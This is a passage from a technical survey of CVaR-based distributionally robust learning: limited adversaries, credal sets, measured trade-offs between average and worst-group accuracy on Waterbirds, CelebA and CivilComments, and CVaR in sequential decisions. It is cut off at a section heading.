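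The adversary can no longer give any weight to the discarded cases. This assumes that at most a fraction ε of the data is corrupt and that the corrupt cases have the highest losses. For the earlier classifier, with losses of 4.6 on mislabelled examples and 0.01 on the others, discarding as many examples as there are wrong labels removes exactly the mislabelled ones. But the learner would also discard a genuine minority with losses of 4.6 every time it recomputed the tail.

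In the constant-prediction example, the result depends heavily on ε. With α = 0.2, discarding 5 per cent of cases removes half of the tens and lowers the prediction from 5 to 2.63. Discarding 10 per cent removes all of the tens and lowers the prediction to 0. This is correct if every ten is a recording error, but if the tens are genuine, a tenth of the population has no influence on the model.

Discarding cases also makes training harder. The objective is the lowest CVaR achievable by removing a fraction ε of the data, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. Training may therefore end in a poor local minimum even if each example's loss is convex, and Sion's theorem no longer guarantees a saddle point.

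### Limiting the adversary's information

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* is meant for groups that are easy to describe but that nobody has named. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs used in its experiments, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network tends to learn the background because it is simple and gives the right class for most training examples. The network then fails on waterbirds over land. A short description can identify this group, but it can't identify randomly mislabelled photographs, which have nothing in common except being mislabelled.

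#### A budget for describing the weighting

The adversary plays a mixed strategy δ over weight functions, and the learner fixes a prior π over them before seeing the data. The allowed weightings are

W(γ) = { E_{w∼δ}[w] : KL(δ‖π) ≤ γ }

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ is the budget.

The budget is like a limit on the length of a message. If the prior is uniform over K weight functions, choosing one of them with certainty takes log₂K bits, or ln K nats, the unit of γ. Choosing among 1,024 simple rules therefore takes 10 bits. At a 2 per cent error rate, 200 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels, and picking out an arbitrary set of that size takes about 1,400 bits. A small budget can thus allow the simple rules and exclude the mislabelled set.

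The method assumes that the real shift makes only simple groups more common, meaning groups that can be described within the budget. It does not protect groups with complicated descriptions, such as patients with a particular combination of many symptoms. The prior determines which groups count as simple.

#### When the threshold stops working

In ordinary CVaR training, the learner chooses η, which forces the weights to average α. If no allowed weighting has that average, the learner can lower R without limit by changing η.

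Suppose the prior is uniform over all ways of giving each of ten examples a weight of 0 or 1. At γ = 0, the only allowed weighting gives every example a weight of 1/2. With α = 0.2, R is η + 5 × 0.5 × E[ℓ − η], or 2.5E[ℓ] − 1.5η. Even if η can't exceed 8, the largest of the ten losses, the learner reaches a value of 5 − 12 = −7, although no loss is negative. For the weights to average 0.2, γ must be at least 1.93 with ten examples and about 1,930 with 10,000.

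Choosing a prior whose average weighting gives every example a weight of α avoids the problem. R then equals the ordinary average loss at γ = 0, and a larger γ lets the adversary move from ERM towards CVaR. More generally, because the set W(γ) is convex, if it contains one weighting that averages at most α and another that averages at least α, some blend of the two averages exactly α. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* doesn't include this condition in its definition.

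#### Two implementations

In practice, the paper uses a small network or a linear layer as the adversary. For each example, the adversary takes the features from the learner's last layer and the recorded label, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. If the learner's features contain no information about a trait, the adversary can't find groups defined by that trait.

The network version uses a variational information bottleneck. It maps the features to the mean and variance of a normal distribution, draws a random code from that distribution, and computes the weight from the code. A penalty proportional to the distribution's KL divergence from a standard normal limits how much information the code contains about the example. The budget γ is a different constraint, which limits the choice of weight function.

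The linear version penalises the squared length of the adversary's parameter vector. The appendix connects this penalty to γ by taking a prior density proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²) and mixed strategies with the same shape centred at θ_w. The divergence is then ‖θ_w‖², so the budget limits the length of θ_w to √γ. This calculation averages the parameters, while W(γ) averages the weight functions. The two averages agree if the weights are linear in the parameters, but they match only approximately here because the implementation passes the linear output through an S-shaped function to keep it between 0 and 1.

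In each round, the learner takes a gradient step to lower its weighted loss, and the adversary takes one to raise

E[w(ℓ(h) − η)] − penalty

The user sets η as a hyperparameter; the learner doesn't optimise it. It is expressed as a share of the highest losses, 5 per cent on two of the paper's datasets and 10 per cent on the other three. The weights then need not average α, so the method isn't exactly CVaR training with fewer weightings. The reported settings were those with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the method needs group labels for that data, but not for the training examples. According to the paper, tuning without group labels gives considerably lower worst-group accuracy.

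The paper's experiments suggest that the restriction changes which examples receive weight. In synthetic data with a real minority and randomly flipped labels, an adversary restricted to a few features gave extra weight only to the minority, while Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on the examples a first model got wrong, gave it mainly to the flipped labels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the 10% of examples with the highest weights contained a larger share of the true minority than under CVaR. Weakening the bottleneck penalty brought the results close to those of CVaR. Both image datasets suit the method because their minorities are defined by a label and one simple attribute.

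#### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

Theorem 5.1 concerns estimation from n examples. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and M, that a convex set of d parameters describes the models, and that changing the parameters by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's worst-case objective exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

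(M/α) √((γ + log(1/δ) + (d + 1)log(L²n/γ) + log n)/(2n − 1))

Here δ is the probability of failure, and both worst cases include only weightings in W(γ).

The budget γ usually contributes little to this bound. With M = L = 1, α = 0.1, n = 10,000, d = 10, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the expression is 0.70, and dropping γ as a separate term lowers it only to 0.66. The theorem also does not show that restricting the adversary makes estimation easier than in ordinary CVaR training. In ordinary training, the threshold formula replaces the adversary with the single number η, so bounds like the one by Curi and colleagues contain no term for the adversary's complexity.

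The paper also notes that the learned model may come close to the best value of the restricted objective and still be bad, for instance if the adversary can isolate the mislabelled examples within its budget. A separate bound on excess risk (which is the largest regret over the allowed distributions) is meant to address this.

#### The excess-risk bounds

Theorem 5.2 gives such a bound when the weightings belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions with a norm that measures their size and roughness. The norm can be at most B, where B ≤ 1. The eigenvalues of the kernel, which describe how much the functions can vary, must shrink at least as fast as j^(−2/γ) for some γ below 2. Here γ controls smoothness directly. The learner finds the adversary's weights by kernel ridge regression, a penalised least-squares method. For small enough γ, the estimation error is at most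 of order

(1/n)(log(1/δ) + (d + 1)log(nB^(−γ)L^(γ/2)))

and the excess risk is at most of order B.

The second bound is uninformative for real distributions, although it seems to imply that a small B prevents pessimism. The bound in the proof is M/α times the largest root-mean-square weight, and the theorem treats M/α as a constant. Weights that correspond to a distribution average α, so their root mean square is at least α and the bound is at least M. Losses between 0 and M can never produce a regret above M. The bound is smaller than M only if B is so small that no allowed weighting corresponds to a distribution.

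Theorem 5.4 covers an algorithm in which the players repeatedly adjust their choices. The adversary uses "follow the regularised leader" with an entropy penalty, which gives more probability to groupings that have had high payoffs so far. The learner's regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex and that the VC dimension of W(γ) is of order γ. (The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the weightings can divide into two groups in every possible way.) The adversary then has at most about n^γ different groupings of n examples. The averages of the players' choices approach the equilibrium at a rate of √(γ log n/T), so fewer rounds are needed when the adversary is simpler (smaller γ). This rate omits a factor of M/α, the scale of the payoffs.

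The theorem also states that the excess risk on the training data is at most of order

(M/α)(1 − 1/n^γ)

The table gives this bound for n = 10,000.

| γ | Bound as a share of M/α | Bound at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.8% | 0.88M |
| 0.1 | 60.2% | 6.02M |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 9.90M |
| 1 | 99.99% | 10.00M |

At γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the bound is about ten times the largest regret any model can have. Ignoring constants, it falls below M only if γ is less than about 0.011. But γ is a VC dimension, so it must be a whole number, and at γ = 0 the adversary has only one grouping to choose from. The bound therefore guarantees little unless the adversary has almost no choice.

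Even this depends on a doubtful claim in the proof, that the adversary's equilibrium strategy is uniform over all possible groupings. An adversary would normally prefer the groupings with the highest losses, as in the ten-loss example. Without the claim, the factor 1 − 1/n^γ becomes 1. The evidence that a limited adversary reduces pessimism is therefore experimental, and the experiments use neural networks with a fixed η, a setting none of these theorems covers.

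### Letting the evidence set the limits

The restrictions so far require the user to choose a floor, a list of groups or a budget. Löhr and colleagues instead let the amount of nearby training data determine how much to restrict the adversary. They use a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence.

For a new input x, their method compares a trained network's features for x with its features for each training example. Similar examples count for up to 1 and distant ones for almost nothing. The total is the evidence e(x), and the weighted class shares give a local estimate p̂. A class distribution p belongs to the set if

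KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/c)/e(x)

where c is a plausibility level between 0 and 1. (The method then uses the range of each class's probability within this set.) Suppose p̂ gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and c = 0.1. If the evidence amounts to 10 examples, the rarer class may have a probability of up to 0.40. With 100 examples, the limit is 0.18.

The learner then picks the prediction with the lowest worst-case excess over a threshold, where the adversary may choose any distribution in the credal set. At c = 1, the set contains only the local estimate, and the rule gives the ordinary CVaR prediction. At α = 1, the threshold has no effect, and under log loss the rule picks the most uncertain distribution in the set. In the example, that distribution is (0.60, 0.40) with little evidence and (0.82, 0.18) with more.

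This method can remove weightings from the CVaR set, but it can also add distributions that CVaR misses when the local estimate is wrong, such as one where a class is more common near x than the few examples there suggest. It is therefore less cautious than plain CVaR only if the user also raises α. It depends on the network's features, because an unfamiliar case whose features resemble those of many training examples gets a narrow set. Löhr and colleagues report that it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of expected performance in classification, under distribution shift and in reinforcement learning.

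Gotoh and colleagues also use their measure of worst-case sensitivity to choose between types of sets. For CVaR, this sensitivity is the average loss minus the smallest loss. For smooth f-divergences, such as the chi-square divergence, it is proportional to the standard deviation. For total variation, which limits how much probability the adversary can move, it is proportional to the largest loss minus the smallest.

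For the ten losses, these three quantities are 2, 2.53 and 8. Changing the loss of 8 to 80 raises them to 9.2, 23.7 and 80, so one extreme case affects a small total-variation set most and a small CVaR set least. CVaR becomes more sensitive to the extreme case as α falls, and at α = 0.1 it equals the largest loss. Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the set whose sensitivity matches the errors that would do most harm, and warn that a poorly chosen set can give a solution more fragile than the ERM one. If robustness still reduces average performance too much, they suggest changing the system itself. In their inventory example, a contract that lets the seller return unsold stock lowers the sensitivity directly.

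## Measured trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy

The evidence on how much these restrictions help comes mostly from a few public datasets with labelled groups. Researchers train a model, then report its average test accuracy and its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

### The test beds

Three of the datasets have groups defined by a class and an attribute. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists their sizes.

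- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures (1.2 per cent).
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the model must tell whether the person is blond. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 photographs (0.9 per cent).
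- CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in the 16 groups described earlier. The smallest has 1,003 of 148,304 comments (0.7 per cent).

The CVaR bound covers groups this small only if α is about 0.01 or less. At that level, choosing the highest losses within a batch of 64 means training on only the single example with the highest loss.

In the other two datasets, the test data come from new times or places. In FMoW, the model identifies land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from after, and the groups are world regions. In Camelyon17, the model detects tumours in tissue slides, and the test slides come from hospitals that supplied no training slides.

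### What worst-group accuracy costs

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compared its own method, the information-limited adversary, with several others on these datasets. It took the settings for the competing methods from earlier work, so small differences in its favour deserve less trust than large ones. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent, over five runs.

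| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 / 71.0 | 95.4 / 46.9 | 92.3 / 57.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 96.3 / 75.5 | 82.2 / 64.7 | 92.3 / 60.2 |
| Class balancing | 93.7 / 85.8 | 84.9 / 80.4 | 91.7 / 67.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.2 / 86.6 | 87.6 / 81.3 | 90.8 / 69.4 |
| Limited adversary (network) | 94.1 / 86.3 | 86.7 / 80.9 | 90.5 / 68.7 |
| Limited adversary (linear) | 93.8 / 86.4 | 87.7 / 80.4 | 91.0 / 68.9 |
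| Group DRO | 93.2 / 91.1 | 92.3 / 88.4 | 88.5 / 70.0 |

Only group DRO had group labels for the training examples. Class balancing reweights the examples without an adversary so that each class counts equally.

One measure of the trade-off is how many points of average accuracy a method loses, compared with ERM, for each point of worst-group accuracy it gains.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
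|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Limited adversary (network) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Limited adversary (linear) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Group DRO | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO loses the least average accuracy of the methods compared, but it raises worst-group accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 20.1 for group DRO. On CivilComments, it raises worst-group accuracy by 3 points without losing average accuracy. On CelebA, it loses 13.2 points of average accuracy and gains 17.8 in worst-group accuracy, while group DRO loses 3.1 and gains 41.5.

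Because the worst groups are so small, even a small drop in average accuracy means many new errors for each one corrected. In a sample of 10,000 CelebA test photographs with the same proportions as the training data, about 85 would show blond men. If blond men are the worst group for every model, group DRO classifies about 35 more of these photographs correctly than ERM does but makes about 345 more errors on the rest, or about ten new errors for each correction. CVaR DRO corrects about 15 and makes about 1,335 new errors, or nearly 90 for each correction.

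These accuracy figures omit some drawbacks. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, such as the lowest precision for any class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct). Accuracy also doesn't measure the distortion of predicted probabilities described earlier. Löhr and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, this distortion occurs whenever predicting the true probabilities would put the loss above the threshold for some outcomes but not all.

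### What the gap reveals about the adversary's set

On CelebA, group DRO beats CVaR DRO by 10.1 points in average accuracy and 23.7 points in worst-group accuracy. Both methods train the same kind of network on the same photographs, so a network with group DRO's scores was also available to CVaR DRO. Protecting blond men therefore doesn't require average accuracy as low as CVaR DRO's. A natural explanation is that CVaR DRO's adversary can choose any set of high-loss photographs, so the network was trained against sets that don't correspond to a labelled group.

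This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary's set, because group DRO also uses group labels. GEORGE, which infers groups by clustering, was trained without them. According to *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 64.9 per cent, almost the same as CVaR DRO's 64.7, but its average accuracy was 92.8 per cent, 10.6 points higher than CVaR DRO's. Avoiding most of CVaR DRO's loss of average accuracy therefore doesn't require group labels.

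Better evidence comes from changing only the penalty on the limited adversary while keeping the learner and data the same. A weak penalty gives results close to those of CVaR DRO, and worst-group accuracy improved only when the penalty became much stronger, so the improvement came from restricting the adversary.

Class balancing comes within 1.2 points of the limited adversary's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. The limited adversary has access to each example's class, so much of its advantage over CVaR DRO may come from giving more weight to the rarer class rather than from finding hidden groups.

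Adding groups defined by two identities brought the CivilComments evaluation to 72 groups. On these, the network version of the limited adversary had a worst-group accuracy of 62.9 per cent, compared with 63.0 for group DRO, 61.9 for class balancing, 56.5 for CVaR DRO and 52.8 for ERM. Group DRO's lead over the limited adversary was therefore 0.1 points, down from 1.3 on the 16 groups used to train group DRO.

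### Shifts to new times and places

On FMoW and Camelyon17, CVaR DRO did worse than ERM on every measure in the 2023 comparison.

| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.3 | 32.4 | 70.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 51.5 | 31.0 | 66.8 |
| Group DRO | 51.9 | 30.4 | 68.5 |
| Limited adversary (linear) | 53.1 | 32.3 | 71.2 |

Reweighting the training slides can't produce slides from a hospital that supplied none, so the CVaR bound doesn't cover this shift. A robust model might still do better in a new hospital, but CVaR DRO gave no measurable benefit here. The results on Camelyon17 also vary a good deal between runs. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, as in the paper's other tables, CVaR DRO's 3.8-point deficit is less than two standard errors.

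Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods help with some kinds of shift but not others. The kinds of shift they consider include attributes absent from the training data, which is the problem with the new hospitals.

In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) trained linear models of Californian house prices on the eastern half of the data and tested them on the western fifth. Compared with ERM, CVaR training raised the average absolute error by about 2 per cent and lowered the average of the worst 2 per cent of errors by only about the same proportion.

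### Label noise and the true minority

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping varying shares of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. Without added noise, Just Train Twice did about as well as the limited adversary. With noise, the limited adversary gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than both Just Train Twice and CVaR DRO.

The synthetic data mentioned earlier show how the damage can occur. Each input has one feature that follows the true label, a misleading one that usually agrees with it, and many that are noise. Under Just Train Twice, the classifier used the noise features to memorise flipped labels and relied partly on the misleading feature. With the restricted adversary, it learned the feature that follows the true label.

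*Contextures* (2025) describes a test that used the same methods to train a small neural network on different versions of COMPAS, a dataset on re-offending. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. After likely outliers were removed, both became stable and did better than ERM. Adding label noise made them unstable again and sharply lowered their accuracy, while ERM hardly changed. CVaR DRO can thus improve on ERM when the data are clean, but a modest number of bad examples can reverse the result.

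*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* examined the tenth of the examples with the highest weights in its experiments on real photographs. A larger share of these examples belonged to the true minority under the limited adversary than under CVaR DRO. By the end of training, this share (the precision) was also higher than under Just Train Twice, while the share of the minority that fell within the tenth (the recall) was similar.

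In this test, precision can't exceed 12 per cent if only the 56 waterbirds on land count as the minority, because a tenth of the Waterbirds training set is about 480 pictures. Even an adversary that finds all 56 puts most of its extra weight on other pictures.

These noise experiments suit the limited adversary because randomly flipped labels follow no simple rule, whereas real labelling errors often do. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects the labels of three bird species in Waterbirds. An error that affects a whole species follows a simple rule, so a limited adversary might be able to single out the mislabelled examples.

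### Choosing a model without group labels

Most of the results above depend on group-labelled validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate and stopping time, even when the training examples have no group labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also varied the share of group labels available for this choice. With no group labels, it chose settings by average accuracy alone. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy.

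| Method | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, 10% | CelebA, no labels | CelebA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 63.9 | 74.1 | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.7 | 84.4 | 42.1 | 80.3 |
| Limited adversary (network) | 69.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 | 79.9 |
| Limited adversary (linear) | 68.9 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 80.4 |

Without group labels, CVaR DRO scored below the main comparison's ERM figures of 71.0 on Waterbirds and 46.9 on CelebA. This shows that a robust objective can fail to protect a minority when it is tuned only for average accuracy, because settings that protect the minority often lower the average and so tend to be rejected. The two experiments may have chosen their settings differently, so the results don't prove that ERM would win under identical rules.

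Increasing the share of available labels from 2 to 5 per cent raised CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4 to 60.4 per cent.

Newer work also depends on group labels to choose models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to train without group labels. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class works surprisingly well without any group labels. This rule makes sense for a group like blond men, whose errors lower the accuracy of the blond class, but it would be less useful for a group whose errors are spread evenly over the classes.

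### Networks that fit every training example

When a large network brings every training loss close to zero, there are no large losses left to reduce, and ERM and CVaR training have almost the same minimum. Many different networks can reach this point, and they may perform very differently on new data. The objective has nearly the same value for all of them, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

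Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that for some models this path leads to the ERM solution whatever the weights. A small linear model illustrates the argument. Let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and 0, and let all three parameters start at zero. Under squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of one or both inputs to the parameters, which therefore always have the form

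a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1)

Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. ERM converges to this solution. CVaR training at α = 0.5 updates only on the example with the higher loss, so its parameters follow a different path, but if it fits both labels it must reach the same solution.

The general theorem applies to linear models trained with squared loss on linearly independent inputs, using any reweighting method that brings the training loss to zero. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters in an experiment with six images of digits.

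Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, but they assume that every example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR gives zero weight to examples outside the tail, so this extension doesn't cover it. For CVaR, the theorem supports only the conclusion that a linear model gains nothing from the objective once it fits all the training data.

#### Regularisation and early stopping

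Regularisation penalises large parameters, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every example. Both can leave some training losses well above zero, so the adversary still has high-loss examples to upweight. Zhai and colleagues proved that a penalty must substantially worsen the fit to the training data to have much effect. With a weaker penalty, the final model stays close to the ERM model.

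*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports group DRO results that show how large the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy can be.

| Dataset | Penalty strength | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.0001 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 93.7 | 85.4 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | 97.3 | 76.5 |
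| Waterbirds | 1 | 96.1 | 84.2 |

On CelebA, group DRO with the weak penalty had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM in the 2023 comparison, even though group DRO uses group labels. The stronger penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 43 points and lowered its average accuracy by 1.1 points. The 2023 comparison used regularisation and early stopping for both its own method and the competing ones, so its figures reflect the combined effects of the objectives and these techniques.

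*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO can reach a low training loss on a minority group without reaching high test accuracy on it. For example, a network can memorise 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

### Which findings have held

Recent papers report group DRO scores close to those reported in 2023. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 90.6 per cent on Waterbirds, 89.3 on CelebA and 69.0 on CivilComments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 91.4 on Waterbirds and 88.9 on CelebA.

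This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because papers often reuse each other's baseline results. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* takes many of its figures from the original papers, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that all its group DRO figures come from earlier work. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training recipe. On Waterbirds, the strongly penalised group DRO model reached 84.2 per cent, about 7 points lower than in the 2023 comparison, although its average accuracy was 3 points higher.

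Chen, Berrett and colleagues tested the objectives on CivilComments with a simple linear classifier on fixed text features, running each method 20 times. They too were proposing a competing method, which is group DRO with an added penalty for the highest plausible loss.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 2.2 | – |
| CVaR DRO | 83.5 | 23.0 | 0.27 |
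| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 | 0.28 |
| Group DRO with added penalty | 82.8 | 51.6 | 0.13 |

The three older methods rank in the same order on worst-group accuracy as in 2023, but the gaps between them are very different. CVaR DRO gained 3 points of worst-group accuracy with a language network and lost no average accuracy, while with the linear classifier it gained 21 points and lost 5.6 points of average accuracy. ERM with the language network reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.2 per cent, higher than any robust method reached with the linear classifier, so on this dataset better features mattered more than the choice of objective. As on CelebA, one robust method beat another on both measures, so a high worst-group score does not necessarily require a low average score.

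Group DRO's scores also depend on what each group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group between training and testing, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. Group DRO's adversary can change how common a group is but not the mix of species within it, so its training objective doesn't prepare a model for this shift.

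## Sequential decisions and language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes a series of actions and tries to maximise the total reward of the whole episode, called the return. It chooses a policy, which is a rule for picking each action from what has happened so far. The loss is now minus the return, so the tail consists of the lowest α of returns. CVaR is the average of those returns, which the learner maximises and the adversary minimises. With Z for the return under a policy π, the threshold formula becomes

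CVaR(π) = max over η of { η − (1/α)E[(η − Z)₊] }

### Keeping a running total

The learner maximises this expression over both the policy and η, so it can find the best policy for each fixed η and then search over η. For a fixed η, the best policy minimises the average shortfall, where the shortfall is the amount by which the return falls below η. Standard reinforcement learning can do this because the objective is an ordinary average, but the policy needs the reward collected so far as an input, since the shortfall depends on the whole return. Löhr and colleagues point out that in supervised learning, fixing the threshold leaves a separate problem for each input. The steps of an episode don't separate in this way because the shortfall depends on their combined reward.

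Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the learner does. In the second, the learner chooses between a safe reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 12 with equal probability. The learner has four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Four equally likely returns | Average | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4, 4, 14, 14 | 9 | 4 |
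| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 11 | 5 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 4, 4, 10, 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0, 12, 14, 14 | 10 | 6 |

The CVaR-optimal policy gambles only when the first reward is 0. A policy that ignores the running total must act the same way in both cases and can reach only 5.

The search over η finds the same policy. At η = 12, after a first reward of 0, the safe choice falls short by 8 and the gamble by 6 on average. After a first reward of 10, the safe choice has no shortfall and the gamble falls short by 1 on average. The best policy therefore has an average shortfall of 3, and the formula gives 12 − 3/0.5 = 6.

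| η | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 10 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | safe | either | 4 |
| 8 | either | either | 4 |
| 10 | gamble | either | 5 |
| 12 | gamble | safe | 6 |
| 14 | gamble | safe | 6 |
| 16 | gamble | safe | 4 |

Every η from 4 to 8 gives a value of 4, so a learner that makes only small changes to η could stop there and miss the higher value of 6. For a fixed policy, the formula is concave in η, so every local maximum is also the global maximum. When the learner also re-optimises the policy for each η, it has to search the whole range.

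A cautious learner gambles when it is behind because the penalty below η grows in proportion to the shortfall. Only the average matters there, and the gamble has the higher average. But if the learner received 0 and then applied CVaR at α = 0.5 afresh to the second step, it would abandon its original plan and take the safe 4, because the worst half of the gamble pays 0. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) give this time inconsistency as one reason why CVaR is hard to optimise over a sequence of actions.

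Tracking the running total makes the problem harder to solve in practice, too. The total can take any value, so even a problem with a handful of states becomes one with a continuous range of states. The search also has to start again for each α.

### A budget for distorting transitions

Another way to break up the problem is to track the adversary's limit step by step. Over a complete episode, the adversary can multiply the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1/α, and it can use up this factor gradually. With α = 0.1, it starts with a factor of 10. If it doubles the probability of a bad first transition, a factor of 5 remains for the rest of that path, as if α were now 0.2. If it instead halves the probability of a first transition, a factor of 20 remains, as if α were 0.05.

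Let s be the current state and P(s′) the probability of moving to state s′ next. If the adversary multiplies this probability by m(s′), then

CVaR_α(s) = min over m of Σ P(s′) m(s′) CVaR_{αm(s′)}(s′)

The values m(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1 under P. In the two-step example, if the policy gambles only after a first reward of 0, the adversary doubles the probability of that reward. This raises α from 0.5 to 1 and uses up the adversary's budget. The average return from there is 6, the CVaR found earlier.

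The current risk level, α, replaces the running total as the extra information. It lies between 0 and 1, so a grid can cover its range. In 2015, Chow and co-authors used this to build a dynamic programme, which works backwards from the last step and stores the best value for each state and risk level. It was meant to find the best policy for every α in a single run. Many later studies adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

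### Where the dynamic programme fails

The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but not when the programme also chooses the actions. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the programme's value can be strictly higher than the CVaR of every policy, no matter how fine the grid of risk levels is.

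In the counterexample, α = 0.5 and an episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the learner chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

With the safe action, half of all episodes return 0 and half return 10, so CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half of episodes consists of the 20 per cent that return −50 and another 30 per cent that return 10, so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The safe action is therefore best, and no policy has a CVaR above 0.

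The dynamic programme gives 4. To see why, let q be the probability the adversary assigns to state 1. It can choose any q from 0 to 1, because α = 0.5 lets it double the original probability of one half. The risk level in state 1 is then q. The table gives the worst average return for each action once the adversary has fixed q.

| q | Risky action | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
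| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A real learner commits to one action, and the adversary then picks the lowest number in that action's column, which is −14 or 0 depending on the action. The programme instead takes the better action for each q first, and the adversary then minimises over the last column, which gives 4. This in effect lets the learner see q before acting. If the adversary put all its weight on state 1 to punish the safe action, the learner would switch to the risky one and average 40. But q describes an imaginary reweighting of the episodes, and a real learner never observes it.

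Sion's theorem justifies this exchange of maximum and minimum under certain conditions, which don't hold here. In the earlier problem with two classifiers, the learner closed such a gap by randomising, provided that the adversary couldn't see the draw. Randomising doesn't close the gap here, because the adversary reweights complete episodes, including the outcomes of the learner's random choices. The CVaR of a random mixture of policies is never higher than the average of their separate CVaRs, so Hau and colleagues needed to check only the two fixed actions.

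At q = 0.6 the two actions tie, so the programme may still return the safe one, which is the better of the two. It can no longer return the best action if state 1 also offers a gamble that pays −2 or 8 with equal probability. With this gamble, the worst half of all episodes returns −2 and 8 equally often, so its CVaR is 3, the highest of the three. But at q = 0.6 its worst average return is 3.8, just below the 4 of the other two. The programme therefore still gives a value of 4 and picks the safe or the risky action, whose true CVaRs are 0 and −14.

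In an appendix, Hau and colleagues give a similar example with three actions. At α = 0.5, the best policy has a CVaR of 50, but the programme computes a value of 100 and returns a policy whose CVaR is 0. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

The running-total method doesn't have this fault, because the learner chooses both the policy and η to maximise the objective, so the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues write value-at-risk as a maximum over the ways of dividing the risk level among the states, and for a similar reason they could prove that a dynamic programme based on risk levels does work for value-at-risk.

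### Why one policy cannot serve every α

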